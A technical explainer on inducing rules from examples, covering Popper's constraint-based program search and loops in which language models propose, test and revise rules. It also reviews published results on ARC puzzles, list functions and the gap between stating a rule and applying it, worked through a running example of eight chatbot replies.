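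*Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) extends the method by also identifying which part of a failed program caused the failure, and excluding other programs based on that part. This can exclude programs that the original constraints miss. It isn't necessarily faster, because the analysis takes time and the extra constraints can slow the solver.

### What the guarantee covers

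Cropper and Morel prove that if any program in the declared space fits all the examples, Popper returns one with the fewest literals. (Each head and each condition counts as one literal, so rule C has four.) This holds because Popper works through programs in order of increasing size and its constraints never exclude a smallest solution.

The proof assumes that every candidate program finishes running. Some Prolog programs run forever, so in practice Popper stops a program after a set time and counts it as a failure. The whole search can also run out of time, and then Popper may return no answer even though one exists.

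A smallest rule isn't necessarily the one the reviewer had in mind. The rival rule that makes an exception only for short replies to clinicians fits the eight replies too, but with the four predicates it takes two rules and eight literals:

```
reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), no_source(X), layperson(X).
reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), no_source(X), long(X).
```

Popper returns rule C because it is half as long, whichever of the two the reviewer really used.

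The proof also does not guarantee that the declared space contains the right rule. Suppose nobody had declared layperson. Replies e4 and e7 would then look identical, since both are short and give a dose without a source, but the reviewer accepted e4 and rejected e7. No rule could fit both decisions, so Popper would exhaust the space and return nothing.

That failure is at least easy to notice. A worse one would occur if the records also included the day of the week, and both replies to clinicians happened to go out on a Sunday while the other six went out on weekdays. The rule "gives_dose, no_source, weekday" would then fit all eight replies with four literals. If layperson were not declared, Popper would return this rule as a smallest one that fits, as the proof guarantees. If both layperson and weekday were declared, the two rules would tie, and Popper could return either.

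### The declared space and how fast it grows

The user limits the space through the language bias. For Popper, the bias must specify which predicates may appear in the head of a rule and which in the conditions, along with the maximum numbers of variables, conditions and rules. Users can also declare types (for example, that the second argument of cites is always a source) and forbid combinations of predicates anywhere in a program.

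Some systems need much more. Metagol, another ILP system, needs templates called metarules, such as:

P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B)

Metagol replaces P, Q and R with actual predicates. Good templates make the search much smaller, but choosing them is hard. Cropper and Morel remark that to supply exactly the right templates for a difficult problem, a user must already know the solution.

Tight limits are tempting because the space grows so quickly. Suppose there are b predicates for the conditions, each with a arguments, and at most v variables. Each predicate can then appear in vᵃ ways, depending on which variables fill its arguments. If a rule may have up to m conditions, the number of possible rules with a given head is:

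C(b × vᵃ, 1) + C(b × vᵃ, 2) + … + C(b × vᵃ, m)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four predicates of the eight replies, with one variable and up to four conditions, this gives 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 15 rules.

Relations make the number far larger. With four predicates of two arguments each, such as cites(X, S), and three variables, there are 4 × 3² = 36 possible conditions. The table starts from rules with up to three of these conditions and then doubles one limit at a time.

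| Limits | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 4 predicates, 3 variables, 3 conditions, 1 rule | 7,806 |
| 8 predicates | 62,268 |
| 6 variables | 497,784 |
| 6 conditions | 2,391,495 |
| Up to 2 rules | 30,470,721 |

Cropper and Morel measured how much their constraints help in spaces like these by comparing Popper with a version that excluded only the exact program it had just tested. Each had one minute to learn which buttons a player must press to win, from 200 winning and 200 losing examples. There were about a million possible rules with 20 buttons and about 10¹⁶ with 200 buttons.

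The version without the constraints could learn rules with at most three conditions when there were 20 buttons, and only one condition when there were 200. Popper learned rules with ten conditions in both cases. The two versions differ only in their constraints, so this is strong evidence that the constraints make such large spaces searchable.

Comparisons between ILP systems are less reliable, because each system has its own settings and suits different problems. Cropper and Morel warn against concluding from their results that one system is better than another. Aleph, which uses set covering, was faster than Popper on the 20-button task when the rule had nine or ten conditions, but slower on the 200-button task when the rule had more than three conditions.

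### Recursive rules and invented predicates

A recursive rule refers to itself. Suppose a reply is unreliable if it cites a withdrawn source, or if it cites something that is itself unreliable:

```
unreliable(X) :- cites(X, Y), withdrawn(Y).
unreliable(X) :- cites(X, Y), unreliable(Y).
```

These two rules handle a chain of citations of any length. Without recursion, a learner would need a separate rule for each length and fail on any chain longer than those in its examples.

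Systems that build one rule at a time have difficulty here because the second rule covers nothing until the first exists, so they usually need separate examples for each rule. Popper avoids this problem by testing whole programs. It must also relax one of its constraints so that it never excludes a recursive program merely because one of its rules covers no positive examples. If all the training examples were long chains, for instance, the first rule alone would cover none of them, but the recursive program would still need it.

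Cropper and Morel tested this on ten list-processing tasks, such as finding a list's last element or checking that it is sorted, most of which need recursion. Popper learned programs from ten positive and ten negative examples of each task, and these programs were 98% to 100% accurate on new lists. The version without the constraints failed to solve six of the ten tasks within five minutes. It learned to check whether all the numbers in a list are even, but took 159 seconds, compared with 4 for Popper. Aleph learned accurate programs for only two tasks, neither of which needs recursion.

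On another task, a robot had to learn to keep moving up until it reached the top of a grid. Popper was about 40 times faster than the version without constraints, and larger grids didn't slow it down. Popper uses the examples only to test finished programs, so grid size doesn't change the number of candidates. Metagol, which builds its programs by running parts of them on the examples, was faster than Popper on a 10 × 10 grid (1 second against 9), but it nearly always ran out of time on grids larger than 20 × 20.

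Predicate invention lets a learner define new predicates of its own. If several rules about replies all need gives_dose and no_source together, a learner could invent:

```
inv1(X) :- gives_dose(X), no_source(X).
```

The other rules can then use inv1 in place of the two conditions. Programs become shorter, and a learner may need fewer examples to find them. Metagol invents predicates automatically, while ILASP needs the user to specify the number and types of each new predicate's arguments. The 2020 version of Popper couldn't invent predicates. New predicates enlarge the search, though, and a person must work out what inv1 means before they can understand the rules that use it.

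### Faster search since 2020

Popper now has a fourth step, which combines partial solutions. Popper keeps any program that covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, such as "Gives_dose, no_source, long", which covers e1 and e2 and none of the accepted replies. It then looks for the smallest set of these programs that together cover every positive example. This helps greatly when a concept needs several rules, because searching for two rules separately takes much less computation than searching through all pairs. With the limits in the first row of the table above, there are 7,806 single rules but more than 30 million pairs. Later versions of Popper can also learn from examples with some wrong labels, which the original couldn't.

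Many candidates are also duplicates. These two rules mean exactly the same thing:

```
reject(A) :- cites(A, B), copied_from(B, C), withdrawn(C).
reject(A) :- cites(A, C), copied_from(C, B), withdrawn(B).
```

Only the names of the variables B and C differ. A rule with eight variables besides A can have up to 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 such versions, and a solver might propose any of them. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) introduces a way to remove many of these duplicates before Popper tests them.

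Their method puts the variables in each condition in alphabetical order and looks for gaps. In the second rule, cites(A, C) skips B. The method allows a gap only if the missing variable appears in a condition that comes earlier in alphabetical order, not counting conditions with one variable, such as withdrawn(B). Here B appears in copied_from(C, B), whose variables in order are B and C, and (B, C) comes after (A, C). The method therefore discards the second rule and keeps the first, which has no gaps.

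Cropper and colleagues prove that the method keeps at least one version of every rule, so it never removes the best program altogether. It leaves some duplicates. Finding them all would be at least as hard as deciding whether any two networks have the same structure, a problem with no known fast general solution.

The largest speed-up they report is for a puzzle about telling eastbound trains from westbound ones. The times below are for generating candidates, without testing them:

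| Variables allowed in a rule | Without symmetry breaking | With symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 1,411 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 9 | 3,600 seconds (time limit) | 17 seconds |

Most problems benefit much less. Across 449 tasks, including visual puzzles, games and a film database, the method made no significant difference to the time for generating candidates on 351 (78%), significantly reduced it on 97 and significantly increased it on one. Where it helped, the median saving was 20 seconds, although some savings were larger than measured because runs stopped at 20 minutes. Total learning time, which includes testing, fell on 128 tasks and rose on 12.

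### A neural network that outputs logical rules

The Neural Rule Inducer, from *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, replaces the search with a neural network trained on millions of random logical formulas. Its only input is a set of statistics for each condition, such as how often the condition is true of positive and of negative examples, so renaming gives_dose to p17 would change nothing. It outputs one or more rules, each a list of conditions, within milliseconds and without retraining for a new problem. On artificial problems with 12 features, it recovered an exact equivalent of the hidden formula 81.7% of the time when the formula was a single rule with three conditions, like rule C, but 24.0% of the time when it consisted of four such rules. On 14 real datasets, its rules averaged 69.7% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the best of eight methods that trained on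 each dataset separately. Twelve of those datasets had more features than any problem the network had trained on, which may explain part of the gap. Unlike Popper, it can't learn relations or recursive rules, and it doesn't guarantee that its rules fit the examples.

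## Finding the rule with a language model

Popper searches a space of candidate rules that the user declares, starting with the smallest. A language model doesn't need a declared space, and it can use what it learned in training about doses, sources and clinicians. But it may repeat a rule that has already failed, and may never write the right one. Researchers therefore run the model in a loop where a program tests each rule and sends the rule's mistakes back to the model.

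### Propose, test, refine

The loop Qiu and colleagues used has two main settings: N, the number of rules the model writes in each round, and T, the maximum number of rounds.

```
feedback = nothing
repeat up to T times:
    ask the model for N rules, given the examples and the feedback
    for each rule:
        translate it into something a program can run
        run it on the examples and record its fit
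    best = the rule with the highest fit
    if best gets every example right: stop
    feedback = the examples that best gets wrong,
               with the right answers and the answers best gave
return best
```

In symbols, each rule in round t is a sample from the model's probability distribution over texts, given the examples D and the feedback d from the round before:

h ~ P(h | D, dₜ₋₁)

The feedback d₀ is empty.

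Suppose that N is 3 and T is 2, and that the program applies each rule to the recorded features of the eight replies. The model might write these rules:

| Round | Reject a reply if... | Fit | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it gives a dose (rule A) | 6 of 8 | e3, e4 |
| 1 | it cites no source | 5 of 8 | e4, e5, e8 |
| 1 | it is long | 5 of 8 | e3, e5, e7 |
| 2 | it gives a dose without a source (rule B) | 7 of 8 | e4 |
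| 2 | it gives a dose and a layperson asked | 7 of 8 | e3 |
| 2 | it gives a dose without a source, unless a clinician asked (rule C) | 8 of 8 | none |

Rule A does best in the first round, so the program reports to the model that rule A rejects e3 and e4, both of which the reviewer accepted. These mistakes are informative because e3 differs from the rejected reply e1 only in having a source, and e4 differs from the rejected reply e7 only in who asked. A model that makes both comparisons has enough information to write rule C, which ends the loop.

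Popper would turn the failure of rule A into a constraint that excludes a family of rules. With a language model, the failure is only added to the prompt as text, which makes a better rule more likely but doesn't exclude any rules.

### What the loop added in 2023

Qiu and colleagues tested the loop with GPT-4 on four datasets. In ACRE, the model must work out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, it gets 14 examples of made-up commands and must find the grammar that translates them. In List Functions, it must find the operation that turns one list of numbers into another. MiniARC consists of puzzles on 5 × 5 grids.

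The table gives task accuracy, the percentage of tasks on which a method got every unseen example right.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no rule | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Majority vote over five direct answers | 29.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4 as its own tester (T = 3, N = 5) | 32.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 |
| Loop, T = 1, N = 1 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.8 |
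| Loop, T = 1, N = 5 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 9.2 |
| Loop, T = 3, N = 1 | 47.0 | 95.0 | 52.8 | 6.9 |
| Loop, T = 3, N = 5 | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |

With three rounds of five rules each, task accuracy rose from 39.6% to 61.2% on List Functions and from 0% to 85% on MiniSCAN. The majority vote over five samples gained almost nothing, so the improvement doesn't come simply from sampling GPT-4 more often.

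Results on MiniARC barely changed. GPT-4 received the grids as text and was poor at recognizing shapes in them, and a model that could take in images did even worse. Qiu and colleagues also suspect that some of these puzzles are better suited to matching patterns than to stating a rule.

In the third row, GPT-4 tested its own answers and wrote its own feedback. This did worse than the full loop on every dataset, but still beat direct answers on ACRE and List Functions. GPT-4 often misapplied rules, including those it had written, so testing with a program worked better.

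Rules also generally lost less accuracy than direct answers when Qiu and colleagues tested harder inputs, with longer lists and larger grids than those in the examples.

### More rules or more rounds

The same table allows a rough comparison between sampling and revising. Sampling five rules in a single round and revising one rule over three rounds scored almost the same on ACRE and List Functions. Revising did much better on MiniSCAN (95% against 70%) and slightly worse on MiniARC. It also generates fewer rules here, at most three instead of five.

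Sampling has a simple mathematical case in its favour. If each rule has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N rules is right is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1, five rules give a 41% chance and 64 rules give 99.9%. In practice the samples are far from independent. A model that misunderstands a puzzle tends to misunderstand it the same way each time, and many of its rules restate the same idea. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a remedy called Mixture of Concepts, in which the model first lists distinct concepts and then writes a rule from each. For the eight replies, the list might be dosage, sourcing, audience and length.

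Some people have used a very large N. A researcher at Redwood Research had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle in ARC, the full-sized collection of grid puzzles on which MiniARC is based. He chose among them by how well they fitted the examples, and got 50% of the public test set right. He also had GPT-4o revise some of the programs and used other refinements, which he says helped substantially.

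### English first, or code directly

A model can also write the program without first stating the rule in English. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches with GPT-4. For each ARC puzzle, GPT-4 wrote 64 rules in English and condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight Python programs for each rule and revised them for up to three rounds, using error messages and wrong outputs.

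| Method | ARC | 1D-ARC (single rows) | List Functions | Text editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17 | 39.6 | 31 | not tested |
| Programs only | 23 | 61.1 | 59 | 94.3 |
| English, then programs | 30 | 73.1 | 69 | 94.3 |

On ARC, the method that started in English scored 24% before revision, only one point more than the programs-only method. Revision widened the lead to seven points, but the programs-only method did not revise its 64 programs. The other columns are better evidence because both methods wrote a similar number of programs for those tasks. Starting in English added 12 points on 1D-ARC and 10 on List Functions. It added nothing on the text-editing tasks, which GPT-4 could nearly always program directly.

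Because the rules are in English, people can also choose or write them. When a person picked a correct rule from GPT-4's 64, if there was one, accuracy on ARC rose to 33%. With rules that people wrote, it reached 45%. Better rules therefore helped a great deal, but even with human-written rules GPT-4 failed on more than half of the puzzles. For comparison, a 2020 program that searched combinations of hand-designed grid operations, without a language model, solved 43% of the same puzzles.

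The rules were condensed to save money. Testing one rule cost up to $1.50, so testing all 64 could have cost $96 per puzzle. Prices have fallen a lot since then, so a developer today might well test them all.

### What to send back, and when to stop

Qiu and colleagues return the mistakes to the model so that it can write a better rule, whereas Wang and colleagues keep the English rule fixed and revise only the program. Wang and colleagues' method can fix a bug in the code, but if the rule itself is wrong, it relies on one of the other seven rules being right.

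They also differ in how many mistakes they return. Wang and colleagues return only the first example that a program gets wrong. A model that starts from rule A would therefore receive e3 but not e4, so it would probably write rule B next and need a third round to reach rule C. Returning every mistake saves rounds with eight examples, but with thousands of long documents the mistakes may not fit in a prompt.

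Most of the gain from revision comes in the first round. On ARC, accuracy for Wang's automated method rose from 24% before any revision to 28% after one round, 28% after two and 30% after three. With human-written rules, it rose from 38% to 44% after one round and 45% after two, and stayed at 45% after three. Revision usually stops when the rule fits every example or after T rounds, whichever comes first. A perfect fit is a sensible target only if all the labels are right.

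### Where the right rule gets lost

*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeated Wang's method with GPT-4o on 100 list functions. Each function had 11 trials. The model saw no examples in the first trial and one more in each later trial, up to ten, and each time it had to predict the output for one new list. The method got 48.7% of these predictions right, close to people's 52.1%.

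GPT-4o scored only 35.9% when it wrote a program directly. The comparison with the full method is uneven, though, because GPT-4o wrote a single program here, while the full method could call the model up to 257 times per trial.

The more useful part of the study tracks the correct rule through the stages. The study used GPT-4o a second time to judge whether each English rule meant the same as the true one.

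- At least one of the 64 rules was correct in 46.4% of trials.
- After GPT-4o condensed the 64 rules into eight, a correct one remained in only 34.5%. Condensing had thrown away about a quarter of the successes.
- When a correct rule survived, the resulting programs got the new example right 95.9% of the time.

On lists, then, GPT-4o failed mostly because it never generated the right rule, rather than because it couldn't write the Python. Sometimes it generated the rule and then discarded it. In the condensing step, the model merges similar rules, and Wang and colleagues had already noticed that merged rules tend to be vague. One of their merged rules was to duplicate a shape "according to the specified pattern", but it didn't specify a pattern.

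Revision could not make up for a bad start. Successful trials averaged about 50 revisions, and failed ones averaged 136. Parab and colleagues conclude that revision mainly fixes faulty code. Their setup may have made revision look less effective than it is, because the revision prompt printed in the paper asks for a function that transforms grids, even though the tasks were about lists. The percentages are out of date because GPT-4o is well behind current models. Developers can still use the method to find which stage of a new system loses the rule.

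### Keeping many rules

The basic loop produces one rule, but some problems need hundreds, and for others it is better to keep several competing rules.

Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, built a library of small rules using a method they call Hypotheses-to-Theories. One of their tests was addition in unfamiliar number systems. In base 9, for example, 7 + 5 is 13, meaning one nine and three ones. GPT-4 worked through training problems step by step and stated each rule as it used it. A program then counted how often each rule appeared and how often the final answer was right when it did.

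Suppose "7 + 5 = 13" appears in 20 solutions, of which 18 are right. Its confidence is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. If "7 + 5 = 12" appears in six solutions, of which one is right, its confidence is 0.17. The library includes a rule if its count and confidence both exceed set minimums. (Zhu and colleagues call the count "coverage", a word that also has other meanings.) GPT-4 then receives the library in its prompt and looks up rules in it when solving new problems.

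This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 57.4% to 78.4% on addition in bases 16, 11 and 9, and from 50.6% to 64.3% on questions about how two family members are related. The weaker GPT-3.5 gained more from GPT-4's rules than from rules it had learned itself. Its accuracy on the family questions rose from 21.2% to 37.6% with its own rules and to 48.4% with GPT-4's.

The method tests each rule indirectly, by crediting it whenever the final answer is right. The model can reach a right answer by luck, so the counts are reliable only over many problems. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 training examples for the family questions. They say the method needs a model that already solves at least a fifth of the problems, and a task that a few hundred rules can describe. *Hypotheses-to-Theories* either keeps a rule or drops it, whereas *RLIE* (2025) uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to give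 each English rule a numerical weight.

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, kept competing rules and worked out how probable each one was. A language model proposes rules in English, and Bayes' rule weighs them:

p(h | x₁, …, xₖ) ∝ p(h) × p(x₁ | h) × … × p(xₖ | h)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of rule h after seeing the examples. The prior p(h) is its probability before seeing them, and each p(xᵢ | h) is the probability of an example if the rule is true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide the results by their total to make them add up to 1. The total should include every possible rule, but Ellis includes only those the language model proposes, usually 50 to 100.

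For the eight replies, suppose the reviewer follows the rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. A label then has a probability of 0.95 if it agrees with the rule and 0.05 if it doesn't. Suppose also that each extra condition halves a rule's prior probability. The table includes the rival rule from the first section, under which a clinician's question excuses a missing source only if the reply is short.

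| Rule | Conditions | Relative prior | Labels right | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.7% |
| Rule B | 2 | 2 | 7 of 8 | 6.5% |
| Rule C | 3 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 61.9% |
| Rival rule | 4 | 0.5 | 8 of 8 | 30.9% |

Now a clinician receives a long reply with a dose and no source. Rule C accepts it, and the other three rules reject it. The probabilities of those three rules add up to a 38% chance that the reviewer would reject the reply. The basic loop would return rule C and accept the reply without reporting that chance.

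Ellis either took his prior from a language model, which gives natural-sounding sentences a higher probability, or tuned the prior to match people's judgements. To calculate the probability of the examples under each rule, he had a model translate the rule from English into Python.

His first test was a game in which people see a few numbers from a hidden category and judge which other numbers belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are nearly certain that the category is powers of two, although all four numbers are also even. Bayes' rule explains why. If numbers are drawn at random from the category, each of these has a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers up to 100" but 1/6 under "powers of two from 2 to 64". All four together are therefore (50 ÷ 6)⁴, or about 4,800, times more probable under the smaller category.

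In a second test, on categories of coloured shapes, the method accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers. A symbolic program fitted the answers slightly less well, even after considering about a billion candidate rules built from 28 hand-picked concepts. The program also couldn't learn "shapes with the majority colour", because none of its concepts could express this, whereas the language model could put it into words. However, the method did well on the shapes only after Ellis tuned the prior to human data, because the untuned prior was too sensitive to how a rule was worded.

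*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) extended this to examples that arrive one at a time. Its program keeps a small set of rules, each written in both English and Python. After each new example, a language model revises some of the rules, and the program reweighs them all. With five proposals per step, the program predicted which of 250 list functions people find hard better than a symbolic search through up to 500,000 programs did. Both studies mainly measure how closely a method resembles people, who make mistakes, so a closer match doesn't always mean more accurate rules.

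### Solving ARC puzzles with English instructions

The best-known contest for these methods is ARC-AGI, the competition version of the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation behind the contest, reports that Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% that year with a loop that evolved Python programs. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model the loop used, scored 14% on its own.

A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, explains that he gave up Python because many of the new rules were too complicated to program neatly. His new system evolved instructions in plain English:

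1. Grok-4, a model from xAI, writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle.
2. Other copies of Grok-4 follow each set on the training examples. The score depends on how many examples come out right, with partial credit for the share of correct cells.
3. If no set is perfect, Grok-4 revises each of the best five separately, after seeing where its output differs from the right one.
4. If that fails too, Grok-4 sees the five highest-scoring sets together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

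The system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25% and the best model on its own scored 16%. On the original puzzles, the system scored 79.6% at a cost of $8.42 per puzzle.

Berman used language models to test the rules, an approach that had worked badly for Qiu and colleagues. Grok-4 was presumably much better at following instructions than the GPT-4 of 2023, but nobody ran Berman's system with Python in place of English, so we can't tell from its score how much switching to English helped. The score also can't be compared directly with his 2024 result, because he changed the model too.

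Hand-built loops did not keep their lead for long. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 without one, at $2.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test with interactive environments. ARC Prize measured 62.7% for the same model on its standard setup, which is the fairer figure for comparing models. It measured 99.9% only with added features for managing the model's context.

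These scores measure correct answers, not stated rules, but they suggest that current models need much less outside help to find patterns. Models trained to reason at length probably propose and reject rules within their own reasoning. An external loop is still useful to someone who wants the rule itself, because it produces a written rule and a record of how well that rule fit each example.

### How the loop fails

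The loop can settle too early on a poor idea because it passes on only the best rule of each round, so the first rule that does well influences all later ones. Suppose the first round had produced "reject a long reply that gives a dose without a source", which beats rule A but wrongly accepts e7. The model would probably extend the rule to "reject a dose without a source if the reply is long or a layperson asked". This is the rival rule reworded, and it fits all eight replies, so the loop would stop before considering rule C.

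People get stuck in the same way. In an experiment described by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, people who first saw 30, 31 and 33 settled on "numbers around 30" and kept that rule even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. When 31 came near the end instead, people settled on "multiples of three" and ignored it. The program made the same errors. People stuck to their first idea more strongly when they had to memorise other numbers at the same time, as did the program when it held 20 rules instead of 70. This is probably why keeping more candidate rules helps.

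For language models by themselves, the evidence is more anecdotal. Berman says that models would confidently call an object symmetrical when it wasn't, and couldn't identify the mistake even after being corrected. One possible remedy is to search a tree of possibilities, so that the search can return to an earlier branch. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM Inductive Reasoning Through Multi-Agent Enhanced Monte Carlo Tree Search*, and argue that such guided search with error correction is essential.

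The loop can also overfit, finding a rule that fits the examples shown but fails on others. Qiu and colleagues suspect this happened on MiniSCAN, where sampling five rules per round scored lower than sampling one (85% against 95%). Picking whichever of the five rules best fits the 14 examples may favour rules that fit them by chance.

Findings seem to conflict on whether a program that fits the examples follows the true rule. Wang and colleagues found only one task where a program passed all the training examples and then failed the test. But in Parab and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged that 45.4% of the programs that passed their test did not match the true rule. When GPT-4o had written no correct rule and a program still fitted every example, the answer for the new example was wrong in about 71% of trials. When a correct rule had reached the programming stage, this happened in about 2%.

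The number of examples explains part of the difference. Parab's early trials had few examples or none, so many wrong programs fitted them. The size of the answers also matters. A program that gets a whole coloured grid right has matched dozens of cells, which rarely happens by luck. Each of the eight replies has only two possible labels. A rule that labelled them at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of fitting all eight, and a loop that tried 64 such rules would have a 22% chance of finding one that fits. A model's candidates aren't random, but a perfect fit on eight yes-or-no labels is still weak evidence, and it gets weaker with every extra rule the loop tries. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models are also prone to overfitting patterns when the examples are noisy.

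The last problem is translating the English rule into code. In one ARC puzzle, a human-written rule referred to the "color pattern" on the left side of the grid. GPT-4 interpreted this as the first three columns and wrote the wrong program. Its own rule referred to a "3x3 colored square" instead, and led to a correct program. Of the 49 puzzles for which GPT-4 wrote a correct rule, only 33 led to correct programs. Translation caused much less trouble on lists, and Qiu and colleagues also found that the programs usually matched the English rules.

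Chatbot replies are probably more like the grids in this respect. If a program's pattern for doses misses a paraphrase, the program will report a mistake. In Qiu's loop, the model would then revise a correct rule. In Wang's loop, the model would revise the program and leave the English rule alone, but after several revisions the program may no longer match the English. In 299 of Parab's trials, GPT-4o had no correct English rule but produced a program that fitted every example and got the new one right. Someone who read only the English would have checked a different rule from the one the computer was running.

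## Applying the rule to new cases

A computer can run a logic clause or a Python function on unlabelled replies. A rule in free English, such as "reject condescending replies", usually needs a language model to apply it, and developers often use the model that wrote the rule. In the best-known experiment on this arrangement, GPT-4 got fewer answers right when applying its own rules than a program did when applying the same rules.

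### The application gap and two related failures

Suppose a model states a rule and also labels replies. It can fail in three ways, and each needs its own measurement.

| Failure | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model states a good rule but misapplies it | It writes rule C, then rejects e4 although a clinician asked | The accuracy of the same rule when a program applies it and when the model does |
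| The model answers correctly without having the rule | It labels all eight replies correctly but states rule B | How often a right answer comes with a wrong rule |
| The stated rule doesn't drive the answers | It states rule C but labels replies by the rival rule, which excuses a clinician's reply only if it is short | How often the model's labels match those its stated rule would give, whether or not they are right |

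The application gap measures the first failure. For a rule h and a set of new examples, it is a difference between two accuracies:

application gap(h) = accuracy when a program applies h − accuracy when the model that wrote h applies it

In the table's first example, a program running rule C gets 8 of 8 right and the model applying the same rule gets 7 of 8, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points. This gap can only come from how each one applies the rule. The measure assumes that the program applies it correctly. If the program's pattern for doses misses "take a couple of tablets" and the model doesn't, the gap can be negative.

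Measuring the third failure requires test cases on which the likely alternative rules disagree. The four recorded features can combine in 16 ways, and rule C and the rival rule disagree on only one of them, a long reply to a clinician that gives a dose without a source. A model that states rule C but follows the rival rule would match its stated rule on the other 15 combinations.

When the labels and the stated rule disagree, the model may have misapplied the rule or may be following another one. To find out which, a tester can give the rule to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the examples. If the fresh copy applies rule C correctly to the long reply, the model can apply the rule, and the first copy was probably following something else.

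### GPT-4 applying its own rules

Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules it had written in their loop, along with new inputs. Each task had three to ten new items, depending on the dataset, and counted as solved only if every item was right. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Items right, program | Items right, GPT-4 | Gap | Tasks solved, program | Tasks solved, GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
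| ACRE | 82.5 | 77.8 | 4.7 | 59.0 | 47.0 | 12.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3 | 67.6 | 25.7 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| List Functions | 71.2 | 65.8 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 11.2 |
| MiniARC | 18.7 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

The gap is largest on MiniSCAN, where the rules form a grammar. A rule such as "A twice → A A" applies to any phrase A, including one that other rules must translate before it. A priority number determines which rule is applied first. A long command can need several nested replacements in the right order.

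The most quoted result, the drop from 85% to zero, comes largely from the strict scoring. Each MiniSCAN task has ten new items. If GPT-4 gets each one right with a probability of 0.676, independently, it will get all ten right only 0.676¹⁰, or 2%, of the time. The gap of 26 points on single items is a better measure of how badly GPT-4 applied the rules, and it is still large. Two weaker models did even worse. Claude 2 fell from 41.2% of items to 4.0%, and GPT-3.5 from 29.3% to 3.0%.

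Qiu and colleagues tried two common remedies. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step didn't close the gap, and on ACRE it reduced the share of solved tasks from 47% to 25%. A majority vote over five answers changed accuracy on single items by at most about one point. Voting removes random errors, so GPT-4 was probably making the same mistakes each time.

The way the loop selects rules may inflate the gap on lists and grids. The loop keeps an English rule if its Python translation fits the examples. When the English is ambiguous, the surviving rule is one whose translation happened to use the correct reading, and GPT-4 may interpret the same words differently later.

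Even a misapplied rule can be better than none. GPT-4 got 77.8% of the ACRE items right when it applied its own rules and 64.0% when it answered directly. On MiniSCAN the scores were 67.6% and 61.7%, and on lists they were almost the same. Using the rules did clear harm only on MiniARC, where GPT-4 got 10.8% with them and 33.1% without. However, a program had already tested all these rules, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a model would do entirely on its own.

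Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment is in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, which used 214 pairs of school word problems. The model wrote a formula for the first problem in each pair and then had to apply that formula to the second. In one pair, the first problem is about a woman who keeps some of her eggs and sells the rest, and the correct formula is (a − b − c) × d. The second is about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each.

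Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems and then solved 181 of the 191 matching problems. A calculator given those formulas would have solved all 191, so the application gap was about 5 points. When the second problems contained much larger numbers, Qwen3-32B solved only 90 of the 191, and the gap grew to 53 points. The formulas hadn't changed, so the larger gap is mostly due to arithmetic errors.

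Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the problems directly, nearly as many as the larger Qwen3-32B (91.6%). When the models had to use their own formulas, Qwen3-8B solved 72.0% and Qwen3-32B solved 86.9%. Some of Qwen3-8B's loss comes from wrong formulas rather than from failures to apply correct ones. A developer who looked only at direct answers would have missed the larger difference between the models.

### Supplying the correct rule

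Giving a model the correct rule tests whether it can apply the rule without first having to find it. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) compared models that received only examples, models that first wrote a rule from the examples, and models that received the true rule. In one test, the rules were linear functions such as f(x) = 20x − 13, which can be worked out from two examples. If 4 gives 67 and 9 gives 167, the output rises by 100 while the input rises by 5, so the multiplier is 20. Since 20 × 4 is 80, the constant is 67 − 80 = −13.

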